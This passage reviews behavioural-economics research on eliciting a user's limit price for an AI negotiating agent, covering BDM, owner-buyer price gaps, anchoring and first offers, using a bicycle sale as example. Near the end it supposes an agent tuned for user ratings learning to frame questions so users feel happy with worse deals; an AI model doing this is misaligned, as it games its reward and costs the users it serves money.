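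When something other than money matters most to the user, both effects work in the same direction. Suppose the user cares most about keeping strangers away from the house. A stranger offers $205 for the user's bicycle and wants to collect it there, while a colleague offers $185 and will pick it up at work. The agent asks how much more the stranger would have to pay for the two offers to be equally good, and the user says $15. Since the stranger is offering $20 more, the agent accepts the stranger's offer. If asked to choose between the two offers, the same user might well have picked the colleague's. An agent that learns trade-offs only by asking for dollar amounts is therefore likely to underrate whatever the user cares about more than money.

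Asking the user to choose could also mislead the agent. A user who always picks the colleague because "safety comes first" may not have considered how much money this gives up, and might switch to the stranger for $60. The agent can check by varying the stranger's offer, or by showing the user what each answer implies ("You said $15 would make up for it, but you turned down $20") and asking which answer to follow.

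Language models show a similar inconsistency when they give the answers themselves. *LLMs choose the safer gamble yet price the riskier one*, a report on the forum LessWrong, describes an experiment with 25,920 calls to Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3 Flash Preview and DeepSeek V4-Pro. Separate sessions asked a model to choose between two bets and to price each one. If a model picks the safe bet with probability *c* and gives it the higher price with probability *v*, its rate of inconsistency is

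c(1 − v) + (1 − c)v

With *c* at 0.8 and *v* at 0.35, for example, the rate is 0.59. The rate averaged 48.4% at the lowest reasoning settings and 30.7% at the highest, and most reversals involved choosing the safe bet but pricing the long shot higher. Because the answers came from separate sessions, randomness alone would produce some inconsistency, but even pairing the answers to minimise it left a rate of 27.1% at the highest settings. An agent that guesses what its user would want can therefore introduce a reversal of its own, depending on whether it compares the offers or scores them one by one.

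### Four ways to ask for a limit

Researchers who want a person's limit for a single item usually use one of four methods. An open question asks for a figure. A yes-or-no question proposes a price and shows only which side of it the limit is on. Several such questions can narrow the limit down, although the starting price can pull the answers toward it. A price list sets out many prices at once, say every $10 from $100 to $300, and the person marks "sell" or "keep" beside each. The limit lies where the marks change. (With AI agents, researchers have also compared choices with written instructions.)

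The remaining method gives people a reason to answer an open question accurately. Gordon Becker, Morris DeGroot and Jacob Marschak published it in 1964 in *Measuring Utility by a Single-Response Sequential Method*, and researchers call it the Becker-DeGroot-Marschak procedure, or BDM. For a seller, it works as follows:

1. The seller states the lowest price they would take.
2. The experimenter draws an offer at random, for instance by spinning a roulette wheel.
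3. If the offer is at least the stated price, the seller sells and receives the offer, which may be more than they asked.
4. If the offer is lower, the seller keeps the item.

Suppose the bicycle owner's limit is $165 and the random offer can fall anywhere from $100 to $300. An owner who states $200 will miss an offer of $180 that they would have gladly taken. An owner who states $140 may have to sell for $150. Stating $165 avoids both mistakes, and no other figure does better, because the stated price determines whether the sale happens but not how much the seller receives for the bicycle.

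Small errors cost little, as with the buyer's single final offer in the bargaining examples. An error of $10 costs 25 cents on average, and an error of $35 costs about $3. BDM rewards accuracy, but it gives people little reason to be exact to within a few dollars.

An agent could rarely use this procedure in a real negotiation, since somebody would have to honour the random price. If the agent instead keeps the user's limit private and bargains from a separate number, the user has the same incentive to state the limit accurately, provided they understand and believe the arrangement.

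### Imaginary money and misunderstood rules

People may answer differently when they won't have to act on their answer, a difference researchers call *hypothetical bias*. *Accurately Measuring Willingness to Pay for Consumer Goods* (Jonas Schmidt and Tammo Bijmolt, 2020) combined 77 studies of what people said they would pay and what they paid when the purchase was real. The hypothetical figures were 21% too high on average. At that rate, a buyer who would pay at most $200 for a bicycle would tell an agent $242, and the agent could agree to a price the buyer regrets.

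Hypothetical bias was larger for expensive products and for specialty goods. It was also larger for indirect methods, which infer a value from choices among products, than for asking people directly what they would pay. Marketing researchers had generally expected indirect methods to produce less bias. Asking people to choose between imaginary offers therefore does not remove hypothetical bias, even though it resembles the decision the agent has to make.

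These figures concern buyers, so an agent should not assume that sellers' answers are off by the same proportion. An agent can make the question less hypothetical for either side by explaining what it will do with the answer. It might tell a seller, "If someone offers $180 tonight, I will accept without checking with you."

Real consequences do not help a person who misunderstands the rules. In *Misconceptions and Game Form Recognition of the BDM Method* (2014), Cason and Plott used BDM to measure how participants valued a card they could exchange for $2 in cash. Participants should have stated exactly $2, but BDM failed to recover that value, and the researchers traced the failure to a misunderstanding of the procedure. Some participants acted as if they would receive the price they named, in which case asking for more than $2 would make sense.

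A user makes much the same mistake if they hear a question about their limit as a question about their asking price. An agent could adapt Cason and Plott's method to test for this, by first asking about a case with an obvious answer. For example, it could ask for the lowest price the user would accept for a gift card that a shop will readily exchange for $50 in cash. A user who says $60 has probably misunderstood the question, and the agent should explain it again before asking about the bicycle.

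### Owners ask more than buyers offer

*Willingness to pay* is the most a person would pay for something, and *willingness to accept* is the least they would accept to give it up. Standard economic theory predicts that the two should be almost equal for a cheap item that is easy to replace. In experiments, willingness to accept is usually much higher.

*A Review of WTA/WTP Studies* (Horowitz and McConnell, 2002) found that the least sellers would accept averaged about seven times the most buyers would pay across 45 studies, and about three times for ordinary private goods. *A New Meta-Analysis on the WTP/WTA Disparity* (Tunçel and Hammitt, 2014) calculated an average ratio of about 3.3, giving less weight to extreme results. The overall averages of seven and 3.3 include goods such as clean air and personal safety, which few people have ever seen priced, so they are a poor guide to the gap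 for a used bicycle.

In *Experimental Tests of the Endowment Effect and the Coase Theorem*, Daniel Kahneman, Jack Knetsch and Richard Thaler (1990) gave some participants a mug and asked for their selling price. The median was $7.12. Buyers, who had no mug, would pay a median of $2.87. "Choosers", who also had no mug, said at a range of prices whether they would rather receive a mug or the money, and their median was $3.12. Sellers wanted more than twice as much as choosers, even though both groups had the same options of going home with a mug or with cash. Kahneman and colleagues attributed this to the *endowment effect*, the tendency to value a thing more because one owns it, since giving it up feels like a loss.

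Confusion about the procedure could also produce such a gap, because people habitually ask high when selling and bid low when buying. In *The Willingness to Pay–Willingness to Accept Gap*, Charles Plott and Kathryn Zeiler (2005) trained participants thoroughly in BDM, gave them paid practice and kept their answers anonymous. The gap for mugs disappeared. In a comment on the paper, Andrea Isoni, Graham Loomes and Robert Sugden (2011) repeated the training and also found no gap for mugs, but they found a persistent gap for lottery tickets. Plott and Zeiler's unpublished practice data had shown the same gap for lottery tickets.

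*Game Form Misconceptions Do Not Explain the Endowment Effect* (2014) used a price list to test more directly whether confusion explains the effect. The effect was robust even among participants who showed they understood the task by correctly valuing an item with a known cash worth and calculating what their answers would earn them. Clear instructions are worth giving, and they may remove most of the gap for familiar goods like mugs, but an agent cannot count on them to make an owner answer like a buyer.

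The gap between selling and buying prices also varies with the item. In Lichtenstein and Slovic's experiments, students' selling prices for long shots averaged $3.56 above the expected winnings, while their buying prices were about equal to them. For safe bets, selling prices averaged 7 cents below the expected winnings and buying prices 44 cents below. The comparison is rough because the selling and buying experiments used different bets, but asking for a selling price seems to have raised prices far more for long shots than for safe bets.

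An agent that asks only for a user's selling price may not be able to correct for the effect of ownership by applying a discount. In *On the Relation Between Willingness to Accept and Willingness to Pay*, Jonathan Chapman and colleagues (2017) asked 3,000 American adults how much they would accept for a lottery ticket and how much they would pay for one, with real money at stake. The two answers were at best slightly correlated. In earlier experiments with students, the correlation was about 0.15 to 0.2. People who ask a high price as sellers are therefore hardly more likely than others to offer a high price as buyers, so a discount that was right on average would be wrong for most users.

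The wording of the agent's question about keeping the bicycle can therefore change the limit. Suppose the user says they would need $160 to make up for losing the bicycle, but would pay only $140 to buy it back if it were already gone. Adding the earlier example's $25 for the bother of dealing with a stranger gives a limit of $185 from the first answer and $165 from the second. If a buyer's single final offer is equally likely to be anywhere from $100 to $300, the chance of a sale is 57.5% with the higher limit and 67.5% with the lower.

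A seller's agent has reason to start with the owner's question, because it describes the user's actual situation. The agent could then ask the chooser's question, "At the end of the week, would you rather have the bicycle or $170?" If the answers agree, the wording has made little difference. If the user would rather have the $170 but refuses to sell for less than $185, the limit depends partly on a reluctance to part with the bicycle, and the agent can ask whether the user wants that reluctance to count. A buyer's agent should avoid questions that invite the user to imagine already owning the bicycle ("How would you feel if you lost it to another bidder?"), because they may raise the price the user is willing to pay.

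### Asking for a range

All four methods produce a single figure or the point where the answers change, even when the person can't narrow the limit to within $40. *Reservation Price as a Range*, by Tuo Wang, Ramaswamy Venkatesh and Rabikar Chatterjee (2007), extended BDM to measure this uncertainty by asking buyers for three prices: the highest at which they would definitely buy, the one at which they were equally likely to buy or not, and the lowest at which they would definitely refuse. The order is reversed for a seller, so the bicycle's owner might be certain to refuse anything below $150, certain to accept $190 or more, and unsure in between.

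Such an answer suits an agent well, because the agent can refuse offers below $150 and accept offers from $190 up without consulting the user, and pass on only those in between. If offers are spread evenly from $100 to $300, it passes on one in five. The user then decides about a real offer instead of a hypothetical one.

An agent can learn from the width of the range. David Butler and Graham Loomes (2007), in *Imprecision as an Account of the Preference Reversal Phenomenon*, let participants say they thought they preferred an option but were not sure. People were unsure over a wider range of prices for long shots than for safe bets, which left more room for the method of asking to move the answer. Benjamin Enke and Thomas Graeber (2023), in *Cognitive Uncertainty*, asked people how certain they were of their own valuations. Less certain people gave answers that responded less to the details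 of the problem and stayed closer to a middling value. An unsure user looking at a price list from $100 to $300 might therefore settle near $200 mainly because it is in the middle. Asking how confident the user is can help the agent decide how seriously to take the figure.

A range also has a weakness, because people build it from the same kind of answer as a single price. The student in Lichtenstein and Slovic's transcript gave three prices for the long shot, from 500 to 650 points, and priced the safe bet at 400 every time. He still chose the safe bet on every occasion, even though his whole range for the long shot was above his price for the safe bet. For the bicycle, an agent that has heard "between $150 and $190" can test the top of the range with a choice, by asking whether the user would let a buyer with $185 in cash walk away.

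## Experiments on anchors and practice: what moves a stated value and what settles it

When an agent tests the owner's range by asking about a buyer offering $185, it introduces a price the owner never mentioned. Every yes-or-no question about a limit does this. If that price influences the answer, the limit the agent records depends partly on the price it happened to pick.

In the best-known demonstration of anchoring, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman (1974) spun a wheel of fortune in front of each participant and asked whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was higher or lower than the number on the wheel. They then asked for an estimate. People who saw higher numbers gave higher estimates, even though they had watched the wheel produce the numbers. Few people know the answer to that factual question, but they might be expected to know better what a bottle of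 wine is worth to them.

### Prices from a social security number

Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec (2003), in *Coherent Arbitrariness*, tested this on 55 business students at MIT. The researchers showed them six products, including computer accessories, wine and chocolates, without telling them the shop prices, which averaged about $70. Each student turned the last two digits of their social security number into a dollar price, so 25 became $25, and said whether they would buy each product at that price. They then stated the most they would pay for each product. Either answer could lead to a real purchase, and the researchers used BDM for the second.

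Students with above-median digits gave values 57% to 107% higher than the rest, depending on the product. The table shows the average maximum for four of the products, with the class divided into fifths by social security number.

| Last two digits | Cordless trackball | Cordless keyboard | Average wine | Rare wine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest fifth | $8.64 | $16.09 | $8.64 | $11.73 |
| Second fifth | $11.82 | $26.82 | $14.45 | $22.45 |
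| Middle fifth | $13.45 | $29.27 | $12.55 | $18.09 |
| Fourth fifth | $21.18 | $34.55 | $15.45 | $24.55 |
| Highest fifth | $26.18 | $55.64 | $27.91 | $37.55 |

The values make sense within each row, where more than 95% of the students valued the keyboard above the trackball and the rare wine above the average one. They make much less sense when compared between rows, because students with the highest digits would pay more for the average wine than any of the other four groups would pay for the rare one.

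Ariely and colleagues call this pattern *coherent arbitrariness*, meaning that a person's values are sensible relative to one another but their overall level is arbitrary. They suggest that people start with a range of acceptable prices. Suppose a student would pay somewhere between $5 and $30 for the average wine and is asked whether they would pay $25. Because $25 falls within the range, the student could answer either way, but for some reason says yes. That answer then serves as a precedent. If the average wine is worth at least $25, the rare one must be worth more, and every later price has to be consistent with those answers.

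### Why consistent answers do not prove a settled limit

An agent might try to protect itself by checking each answer against nearby prices. Ariely and colleagues included this check in another of their experiments. They played 132 people a 30-second high-pitched scream through headphones, then asked some of them whether, hypothetically, they would hear it again for 10 cents. They asked others about 50 cents and asked a control group neither question. Everyone then named the lowest payment they would accept to hear the noise for 10, 30 or 60 seconds. They did this nine times, with real money and real noise. After each answer, the computer asked whether they would accept 5 cents less and whether they would accept 5 cents more. Anyone who did not answer "no" and then "yes" had to reconsider.

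People who had first seen 50 cents asked for 60 cents on average, and people who had first seen 10 cents asked for 40. The check could not remove this gap because it tested only whether each person's answers agreed with each other. Both groups also charged more for longer noises, in the same proportions, so any single participant's answers would have looked like those of a careful person with a clear price for noise.

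A user's trade-offs could look just as orderly. A user who says that a two-day delay would cost them $10 and a four-day delay $20 seems to have a settled price of $5 a day. If the conversation had started from a lower figure, the same user might have said $4 and $8. Those answers are equally consistent, but they would reverse the agent's choice between the student's two offers.

Trade-offs that involve no money can shift in the same way. Ariely and colleagues asked 59 people in Berkeley to choose between an unpleasant noise and a drink of vinegar mixed with Gatorade. People who were first asked about one minute of noise would put up with 82 seconds on average to avoid the drink, while those first asked about three minutes would put up with 162 seconds.

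The order of questions mattered too. In a version with longer noises and higher pay, participants who priced a ten-minute noise first asked for $5.16. Those who had already priced two shorter noises asked for $7.15, apparently because they had given the lower prices to the shorter noises and had to ask for more for the longer one. The limit an agent gets for one deal could therefore depend on which deals it has already asked about.

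In the same experiment, participants also ranked the noise among annoyances such as missing a bus or spilling an ice cream, and the anchor, taken from digits of their social security numbers, did not affect the ranking. In another experiment, the anchor had no reliable effect on whether people preferred the noise to having a finger squeezed in a vise. The samples were 90 and 44 students, so the experiments could have missed a modest effect. Still, the results give an agent some reason to ask whether the user would mind a trip to the shop more than a stranger at the door before asking for a dollar value for either. The agent cannot derive a limit from this ranking, but it can check whether the user's dollar figures contradict it.

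### Random numbers and meaningful ones

Later experiments with similar designs have often found much weaker effects. *On the Robustness of Anchoring Effects in WTP and WTA Experiments* (Fudenberg, Levine and Maniadis, 2012) reports four experiments with students at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), using random numbers from a computer instead of social security numbers. In the MIT class, the correlation between a student's number and their stated value was between 0.32 and 0.52 for every product. Among 79 UCLA students naming selling prices for goods such as a keyboard and a box of chocolates, the correlations ranged from −0.11 to 0.21. Among 78 naming buying prices, all were close to zero.

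The UCLA students had received an explanation of BDM, but when Fudenberg and colleagues left it out, the results changed little. For simple lotteries, such as a 50% chance of $100, no correlation between the anchor and the stated value exceeded 0.09. Fudenberg and colleagues concluded that anchoring is real but small, partly because students with the highest anchor numbers asked more than those with the lowest for all six goods in the first experiment.

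Other repetitions also found weaker anchoring or none. Maniadis, Tufano and List (2014) repeated the noise experiment with 116 people and found prices 29% higher after the high anchor than after the low one, a difference that was not statistically significant. The original experiment found a 50% difference. In *Field Experiments on Anchoring of Economic Valuations*, Alevy, Landry and List (2015) found no anchoring for peanuts and collectible sports cards.

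Ioannidis, Offerman and Sloof (2020), in *On the effect of anchoring on valuations*, used a random anchor so that nobody could take it as a hint about an item's value. They gave each of 316 participants in Amsterdam a bottle of wine and had them roll a ten-sided die twice to produce a price between €0 and €9.90. Participants said whether they would sell at that price, then named the lowest price they would accept. Those with high rolls asked for €6.07 on average and those with low rolls €5.79, a difference that chance could easily produce.

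The same paper compares 19 studies in which people's valuations had real consequences. When experimenters made clear that the anchor was random, the average effect was close to zero, though only this experiment and those of Fudenberg and colleagues met that standard. When people could take the anchor for a hint, the effect was sizable, and it was larger for unfamiliar things such as unpleasant noises than for ordinary goods. Social security numbers may not count as plainly random, because in one experiment by Gretchen Chapman and Eric Johnson, a third of the participants said they had thought theirs was informative.

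A broader meta-analysis, *Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects*, found a large average effect even after correcting for journals' tendency to publish positive results. It found smaller or no effects when the anchors were random numbers or when participants had money at stake.

Ioannidis and colleagues conclude that anchoring of values comes mostly from people mistaking a useless number for a useful one. If they are right, a number from a wheel of fortune should have little effect on people who know it is random, but a number from an agent could still anchor its user. A user who reads "Would you take $180?" will naturally assume that the agent has looked at the market, even if $180 was only the midpoint of a range the agent was trying to narrow. List prices, recent sales and earlier offers also look informative, and many of them are.

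How much this matters depends on the size of the effect. For ordinary goods and numbers that people could take as hints, the comparison includes 14 results from Jung, Perfecto and Nelson and 18 from Sugden, Zheng and Zizzo. In these results, people gave values 9% to 13% higher after a high number than after a low one. Suppose a 10% effect raises a user's limit from $160 to $176. If the buyer makes a single final offer, as in the bargaining examples, the $16 error costs the user 64 cents on average. A 50% effect, as in the original noise experiment, would raise the limit to $240 and cost the user $16 on average, about a third of the expected gain from the sale. A used bicycle is more like the ordinary goods than the noise, so 10% is the better guess for it. The agent should worry more about a deal unlike anything the user has done before, such as selling the film rights to a memoir.

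Some meaningful numbers should affect the user's limit more than others. The shop's $150 offer should affect it. The neighbour's sale at $220 should raise the target, but it should raise the limit only if the user could find another such buyer. The $600 that the bicycle cost new has little bearing on either. An agent can explain where a number comes from and what it is for: "The shop will pay $150. I picked $180 only to narrow down your answer." If people respond to anchors because they seem informative, that explanation should weaken the effect of the $180 but not that of the $150.

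Correcting each user's answers for anchoring afterwards looks much less promising, because the agent would need to know how strongly that user responds to anchors. *Measurements of Susceptibility to Anchoring are Unreliable* (Röseler, Weber and colleagues, 2024) bases that conclusion on more than 50,000 anchored estimates. Groups may still differ. *It's education, not gender* (Beblo, Beninger and Markowsky, 2017) found that people with less education and less work experience were more anchored in the wage they demanded for a task. If that holds more widely, careless questions do the most harm to users with the least bargaining experience.

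### Opening with "Would you take $120?"

Surveys about public goods, such as cleaning up a lake, often open with a yes-or-no question about one price and then ask for the most the person would pay. Green, Jacowitz, Kahneman and McFadden (1998) found that a higher opening price led people to state a higher maximum, which researchers call a *starting-point effect*. An agent that narrows down a user's limit with a series of yes-or-no questions risks the same effect.

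Ariely and colleagues found that the first amount people consider can affect a later price more than the most recent amount does, even when the first amount came with a different item. They played 44 students three different noises and had them consider a hypothetical payment before pricing each one. For half the students the payments were 10, 50 and then 90 cents, and for the other half the order was reversed. By the third noise, everyone had considered the same three amounts. Students who had started with 10 cents asked for 45 cents for that noise, and those who had started with 90 asked for 63, even though the first group had just considered 90 cents and the second group 10.

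The yes-or-no answers suggest why. At the first question, 55% of students would hear the noise again for 10 cents and 73% would for 90 cents, a difference small enough to be due to chance. By the third question, the figures were 41% and 82%. Ariely and colleagues take this as a sign that the students had no firm price at first and acquired one along the way. If so, the first answer revealed little about what the students wanted, but it helped determine their later answers.

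Suppose the bicycle's owner is undecided about prices between $150 and $190. One agent first asks whether the owner would accept $160. The owner says yes, and the agent then searches below $160. Another agent starts by asking about $180, the owner says no, and that agent searches above $180. If the owner stays consistent with the first answer, the two agents will arrive at limits at least $20 apart. Neither could detect the problem by looking for contradictions in the answers it received.

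People contradict themselves even without anchoring. In the Amsterdam experiment, 51 of the 316 participants accepted the price from the die and then asked for more, or refused it and then named a lower one, even though the second question came directly after the first. A single contradiction is therefore weak evidence that the agent's wording has moved the user, since about one person in six may contradict themselves anyway.

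"Would you take $120?" is also a poor opening question because an owner who knows about the shop's $150 will almost certainly refuse. The agent then learns nothing and has started with a low figure. It would do better to ask for a range before mentioning any price it made up. The owner may still begin from the $600 the bicycle once cost, but the agent can ask how they arrived at the range, and it won't have added an anchor of its own. When a buyer has made a real offer, the agent has to mention the price because the owner has to respond to it.

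### Whether practice settles a value

If first answers are so easy to move, the agent could ask several times and rely on the later ones. The economist Charles Plott's *discovered preference hypothesis* (1996) offers some support. It holds that people have stable preferences but need practice and feedback to find them, so their early answers are unreliable and their later ones come closer to what they want.

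Hoeffler and Ariely (1999), in *Constructing Stable Preferences*, take a position between Plott's and the view that people construct every preference from scratch. They suggest that a new parent buying a stroller has to work out whether a light one is better than a sturdy one, while a parent who has pushed a heavy stroller for a year already knows. They wanted to find out which kinds of experience make preferences stable.

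In Hoeffler and Ariely's main experiment, 84 students evaluated noises that differed in loudness, length and the reward for listening. Some students began by reading descriptions of the noises, and some also heard them. Others began with easy choices, in which two noises were identical but one paid more, or hard choices, in which a better-paid noise might also be louder. All the students then made 45 choices between new noises and rated them afterward. Hoeffler and Ariely counted how often each student's choices contradicted their ratings.

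The students who had not begun with hard choices contradicted themselves less and less over the 45 choices. Those who had begun with hard choices showed no significant trend, which fits Hoeffler and Ariely's conclusion that these students' preferences had settled early. This evidence is not strong, because the groups being compared did not differ significantly in their total number of contradictions. Confidence differed more clearly, with students who had begun with easy choices expressing the strongest preferences and those who had begun with hard choices the weakest.

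Easy questions, such as "Would you rather have $250 or $100 for it?", may therefore make users sure of themselves without helping them decide anything. Choosing between the stranger's higher offer and the colleague's easier pickup is harder, because the user must weigh money against bother. A user who says such a choice is difficult may be making more progress than one who answers at once.

Hoeffler and Ariely also used bicycles, as one of five products in a study of 182 students. The bicycle choice was between a 15-pound model at $400 and a 23-pound model at $180. Students who had to choose between products later gave somewhat narrower ranges for how much each feature should count than students who had only read about the products, though the difference was only marginally statistically significant. The students were judging on behalf of an average student, not for themselves.

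In a third study, 39 students chose among microwave ovens 12 times. As they went on, they chose faster, their ranges narrowed a good deal, and they felt surer of what mattered to them. But 49% of their choices in the second half still contradicted their later ratings, down from 60% in the first half.

Unlike these studies, the noise experiment can show whether practice leads people to the same value from different starting points, because its participants priced the same noises repeatedly after different anchors. If they had been discovering a preference they already had, prices in the 10-cent and 50-cent anchor groups should have converged. Average prices did fall after the first three trials, so participants were adjusting their answers, but the gap between the groups showed no sign of closing over nine trials.

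Competition did not close the gap between low and high anchors either. Ariely and colleagues put 53 students into small auctions, after asking some groups whether they would hear the noise again for 10 cents and the others whether they would for a dollar. In each round, the three lowest bidders heard the noise and received the fourth-lowest bid. Bids within a group became more alike in seven of the eight groups, but they converged on a level that depended on the anchor. The average payment for hearing a noise was 8 cents in the 10-cent groups and 59 cents in the dollar groups. Students who looked to the others in their group for guidance were relying on people who had seen the same arbitrary number.

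Graham Loomes, Chris Starmer and Robert Sugden (2003) call this kind of drift *shaping*. They argue that bids in repeated markets move towards the prices people have observed because people treat those prices as cues to what a thing is worth to them. In *Do markets reveal preferences or shape them?*, Sugden, Loomes and two colleagues later contrasted this account with the view that markets reveal existing preferences. Both accounts predict that values will become steadier with practice, so steadiness alone cannot show which is right.

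The Amsterdam experiment found a similar drift with ordinary wine. After naming a first price, participants traded bottles in groups of two or eight, once as a buyer and once as a seller, and then valued the bottle again. Their valuations moved towards those of their trading partners, and the average distance from the group's original mean fell from €2.06 to €1.64. Other things being equal, a participant who started €1 higher than another ended about 47 cents higher in groups of eight and 64 cents higher in pairs. Participants also valued the bottle about 35 cents higher for each extra euro in the last prices and bids they had seen from others.

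Some of this may be sensible learning, because other people's bids can help someone guess what a bottle costs in a shop. Similarly, suppose the agent relays five offers of around $130 for a bicycle, and the owner's limit falls from $185 to $165. If the owner had been counting on a better buyer, the low offers are a good reason to expect less, but not to enjoy riding the bicycle less. The agent can separate the two effects by asking again what keeping the bicycle would be worth. If the answer has fallen from $160 before the offers to $140, and nothing else has changed, the owner has probably used the buyers' prices to judge their own enjoyment.

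A limit is stable if the user repeats it when the agent asks again. To be right, it must also fit the facts and what the user cares about, and repetition does not test that. In the noise experiment, participants who had first seen 50 cents heard 2.8 noises on average and earned $1.53, while those who had first seen 10 cents heard 4.5 and earned $2.16. The prices in both groups were orderly and lasting, but they cannot show whether the 50-cent group was wise to avoid the noise or passed up money it would have been glad to have.

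## Experiments on how negotiators set and revise their limits

Unlike the people who priced noises and wine, a negotiator has an opponent, who often names a self-serving price early on. If a student opens with "I can do $130", the bicycle's owner has to respond to that offer, and may afterwards think differently about what the bicycle is worth and what to settle for.

### The pull of the first offer

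*First offers as anchors* (Galinsky and Mussweiler, 2001) reports three negotiation experiments. In all three, whichever side made the first offer, buyer or seller, got the better deal, and the first offer strongly predicted the final price.

In HBS Working Knowledge's *When to Make the First Offer in Negotiations*, Galinsky's explanation is that a number affects which features people notice. Real estate agents who saw a high list price thought more about a house's spacious rooms or new roof and less about its small yard. Mechanics who saw a low figure for a car noticed its worn belts more than its low mileage. A user who has just read an offer of $130 may likewise think of the bicycle's rusty chain before its new tyres.

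A 2005 meta-analysis by Orr and Guthrie confirmed the effect. The psychologist Adam Grant, quoted in Kolenda's *Make the First Offer During a Negotiation*, gives a popular estimate that each extra dollar in the first offer adds about 50 cents to the final price. By that estimate, opening at $260 instead of $220 would add about $20 to the price of the bicycle. The estimate is rough and secondhand, and it covers only talks that ended in a deal, so it leaves out buyers who see $260 and never reply.

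Researchers have disagreed about which of a negotiator's reference points matters most. White, Valley, Bazerman, Neale and Peck studied market prices, limits and targets together in 1994, and Blount, Thomas-Hunt and Neale proposed a model of price negotiation based on such reference points in 1996. *Predicting the outcome of a two-party price negotiation* described the literature as still unclear on the question and tested it with 384 experienced managers in 192 simulated sales. The buyer's and seller's intended first offers explained more than 57% of the variation in the result. The distance between a negotiator's target and intended first offer also had a consistent influence. A second study with 106 participants, who faced different consequences if they reached no deal, confirmed the findings.

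Limits can still matter, since a negotiator may work out an opening offer partly from the limit. Kristensen and Gärling (2000), in *Anchor points, reference points, and counteroffers in negotiations*, started from a theory in which a buyer forms a counteroffer by adjusting from the seller's price, and sees an offer as a gain or a loss relative to some reference point, such as the buyer's own limit. A student who would pay up to $210 might therefore make a higher counteroffer when the asking price is $260 than when it is $230, while seeing both prices as losses.

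An agent that knows only the user's limit lacks the number that best predicted the managers' results. It can work out an opening offer itself, but only with more information. In Columbia Business School's *Surprising secret behind negotiating win*, Galinsky advises going first only when one knows what the market, the other side and oneself would each pay for the item. The agent can look up prices for similar bicycles and ask the user what they would pay, but it will usually know least about the particular buyer. An opening offer that is too low gives money away, while one that is too aggressive can antagonise the buyer, according to *DECS 452 Week 6*, course notes from Kellogg's business school.

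A seller can still resist when the buyer makes the first offer. Galinsky and Mussweiler found that the first-offer advantage disappeared when the other negotiator thought about information that conflicted with the offer. Thinking about the opponent's alternatives, the opponent's limit, or one's own target had this effect. That list does not include one's own limit. A seller's limit is a low number, so thinking about it probably does little to counter a low offer. An agent that relays the student's $130 offer and asks for instructions would do better to add that similar bicycles cost $240 in shops, or that the user hoped for $220, than to add only the user's $165 minimum.

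### Better deals that feel worse

*Disconnecting Negotiated Outcomes and Evaluations* (Galinsky, Medvec and Mussweiler, 2002) found that negotiators who focused on their target got better deals than those who focused on their limit, but were less satisfied. An earlier version, *Disconnecting Outcomes and Evaluations*, describes the same pattern when negotiators focused on their target rather than their no-deal alternative.

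A user who sells the bicycle for $200 is $20 short if they were thinking of their $220 target, but $35 ahead if they were thinking of their $165 lower bound. In the last experiment, negotiators who had focused on their targets became more satisfied when the researchers reminded them of their lower bound after the talks.

A target may also help when a deal has several terms. *Achieving optimal agreements* (Leonardelli, Galinsky and colleagues) compared negotiators who focused on succeeding with negotiators who focused on avoiding failure. The first group paid more attention to their goals, were less inclined to settle for a barely acceptable outcome, and found more trades that benefited both sides. Someone selling a bicycle who thinks only "at least $165" may take $170 from a student without asking whether the student would pay $190 if the seller included a lock and waited for payment until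 the student's loan came through.

These experiments used human negotiators, so some of the results may not apply when software does the bargaining. An agent does not become content with $170 because it has been thinking about a limit of $165, but it will still accept $170 if it is instructed to take anything above the limit and the user has given it no higher target. The user's psychology still matters when the agent asks for approval of an offer and when the user judges the finished deal.

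An agent needs the user's target to know how much to hold out for and the user's limit to know which offers to refuse. If it asks for only one, it has to guess the other. Asking for both solves this, provided the user understands the difference. The agent could ask, "What would you be pleased to get?" and separately, "Below what price would you rather I let the buyer go?" It can then use the target to help set its opening offer.

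The minimum and the target also affect how the user sees an offer. If a student offers $170, telling the user that this is above their minimum encourages them to accept, while telling them that it is $50 below their target encourages them to refuse. The agent should show both numbers, because mentioning only one steers the decision. Once the sale is over, reminding the user of their limit can no longer cost them money, and it is a fair way to show what they gained from the deal.

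Bargainers can use this effect against each other. Michael Schaerer and colleagues proposed that someone who makes an offer should ask how it compares with the minimum the other person would accept. They expected the question to bring a better counteroffer and leave the other person happier, and tested this in four experiments. The Program on Negotiation describes the lesson as a way to "make them happy with less". An agent has to ask its own user almost the same question, and asking it just before the user approves an offer could make a poor deal look good.

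User satisfaction is therefore a poor measure of how well an agent negotiates. If a company adjusted its agent to earn high ratings after each sale, the agent could learn to ask users about the lowest price they would accept and never about the price they hope to get. Users would then rate the agent higher even though they sold for less.

### Preferences that change during the talks

A negotiator's view of an offer also depends on who proposed it. *Dynamic Valuation*, by Curhan, Neale and Ross, describes an experiment in which participants played a student and a financial aid officer exchanging proposals for the terms of a loan. Participants liked proposals more after making or accepting them. Officers also liked proposals less after receiving them from the student, but students did not react this way to the officers' proposals. Having participants rate the proposals beforehand, or talk briefly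 before the first offers, altered these effects and changed how often the two sides agreed.

The limit on a package of terms could shift in the same way. Before the talks, the bicycle's owner might regard $205 in four days as slightly better than $190 tonight. If the owner then proposes $190 tonight and the student replies with $205 in four days, the owner may prefer the $190 because it was their own idea. An agent that makes the proposals for its user may reduce this shift, although *Dynamic Valuation* did not test agents. It could also ask the user to rate a few packages before any buyer proposes one, and keep the ratings for comparison.

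Gimpel suggests in *Endogenous Preferences in Multi-Issue Bargaining* that such shifts could happen because negotiators have a separate reference point for each term, and offers move those points during the talks. Once a buyer has mentioned paying in cash tonight, a later proposal to pay on Friday feels like a loss to the seller, even if the seller never expected cash tonight.

Gimpel also cites evidence that about 25% of negotiators acted against the preferences researchers had elicited from them beforehand. This suggests that an agent should be wary of relying on a single interview before the talks. The evidence does not show whether the preferences these negotiators stated or the ones they acted on were mistaken. Some may have answered the first questions carelessly and learned what they wanted when they saw real proposals, and others may have given in.

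### Whether to fix the limit beforehand

Advisers often tell negotiators to settle their limit early and keep to it. "You should never take anything lower than your reservation price," Erika Hall told Emory Business (2016). WinWinLose's *What is a reservation point?* recommends writing the number down before the talks and linking it to a specific alternative. The negotiator can then check the written limit when a buyer offers cash in person.

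A seller's lowest acceptable price can differ from buyer to buyer even when the seller's preferences stay the same. In Hall's example, the owner of a company wants at least $1 million for it. One buyer offers $1 million and promises to keep all the employees, which the owner values at $100,000. A buyer who makes no such promise would have to offer $1.1 million to match. Similarly, someone who wants $165 from a stranger, including $25 for the bother of dealing with one, can accept $140 from a colleague who involves no bother.

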